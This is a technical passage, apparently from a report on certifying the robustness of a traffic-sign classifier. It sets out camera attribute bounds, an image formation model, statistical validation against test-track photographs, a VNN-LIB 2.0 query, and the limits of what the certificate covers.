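| Sideways position s | ±2 cm | Vibration | The sign shifts by 1 pixel |
| Roll ρ | ±2° | The car leans | The sign's edge moves by 0.5 pixels |
| Distance d | 19.75 to 20.25 m | Movement between frames | The sign's edge moves by 0.2 pixels |

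At 50 km/h and 30 images per second, the car moves 46 centimetres between frames, slightly less than the 50-centimetre distance range. About 65 certificates, one per frame, would therefore cover every distance from 40 to 10 metres.

The image formation model works backwards from each pixel (i, j) of the new image, measured from the centre, to its source in the photograph:

a = (d/20)(i cos ρ + j sin ρ) + 50s

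b = (d/20)(−i sin ρ + j cos ρ)

With s in metres, a movement of 0.02 gives the shift of 1 pixel in the table. If W is the photograph's interpolated value at (a, b), the perturbation set contains every image of the form

x′ = clip(αW + β) + e, with every |eᵢ| ≤ ε and every value of x′ between 0 and 1

The model takes W from the whole photograph, so a small movement does not leave an empty strip at the edge of the crop. The term e allows for errors in the model. For every x′ in the set, "speed limit 30" must score higher than each of the other 42 classes.

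To check how well the model fits the camera, engineers can photograph the sign on a test track while the attributes vary within their bounds. For each photograph, they search for the attribute values within the bounds with which the model best reproduces it, and record the largest remaining error in any pixel. Containment needs only one such set of values, so the engineers do not have to measure the camera's position exactly. If ε is the largest error in 299 independent photographs, they can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of photographs taken under the same conditions have a larger error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. The exact proof about the network therefore applies to the camera's photographs only with this statistical guarantee.

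This test would reveal two problems with the model, the first of which is interpolation error. Suppose a sharp edge between black and white runs through the middle of a pixel, giving it the value 0.5. After a shift of half a pixel, the camera would record a clean step from 0 to 1, but interpolation gives 0.25 and 0.75. That error of 0.25 is about eight times the radius of the 8/255 ball. If the lens spreads the edge over four pixels, the error falls to about 0.03, roughly the radius of the ball. Engineers could avoid this error by computing the pixel values from the sign's official drawing, much as Santa Cruz and colleagues did with polygons, but the specification would then need further attributes for dirt and faded paint.

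The second problem is the background, which fills about 31% of the crop around a round sign and shifts less than the sign when the camera moves sideways. Either the specification allows larger errors outside the sign's outline, or the software replaces the background with plain grey before classification.

**The query.** With two networks, VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this specification. The camera network contains the photograph as fixed values and takes the five attributes as inputs. These are some of the lines, for ε = 0.03:

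```
(declare-network camera
  (declare-input A float32 [5])
  (declare-output C float32 [3,32,32]))
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X float32 [3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y float32 [43]))
(assert (>= A[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.2))
(assert (<= (- X[0,0,0] C[0,0,0]) 0.03))
(assert (<= (- C[0,0,0] X[0,0,0]) 0.03))
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[2] Y[1])))
```

A[0] is the gain, and Y[1] is the score for "speed limit 30". The full query has 10 limits on the attributes, 6,144 on the differences between the camera network's output and the classifier's input, and 42 rival classes in the last line. Answering the query is harder than writing it, partly because the error term adds 3,072 free values to the five attributes. The interpolation formula is also difficult for a verifier to bound, so in practice one would probably replace the camera network with linear bounds on each pixel,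 as DeepG does.

**What the specification does not cover.** A reader of the certificate needs this list as much as the bounds:

- stickers, patches, and infrared or projected patterns
- shadows that cross the sign, coloured light, and spots or streaks of glare
- motion blur, flicker and a rolling shutter, beyond what fits within ε
- branches or vehicles that hide part of the sign
- a sign that is turned away from the camera or bent
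- mistakes by the software that finds and crops the sign
- a camera with a different lens or calibration
- other signs, and other photographs of the same sign

Some of these changes could become attributes with their own bounds, and a patch defence could supply a separate certificate for stickers. Others will emerge only in use, and the regular data collection in the draft of Part 3 would help identify them. If no attribute values within the bounds reproduce a road photograph to within ε, the certificate did not cover that photograph, and engineers can look for the reason.
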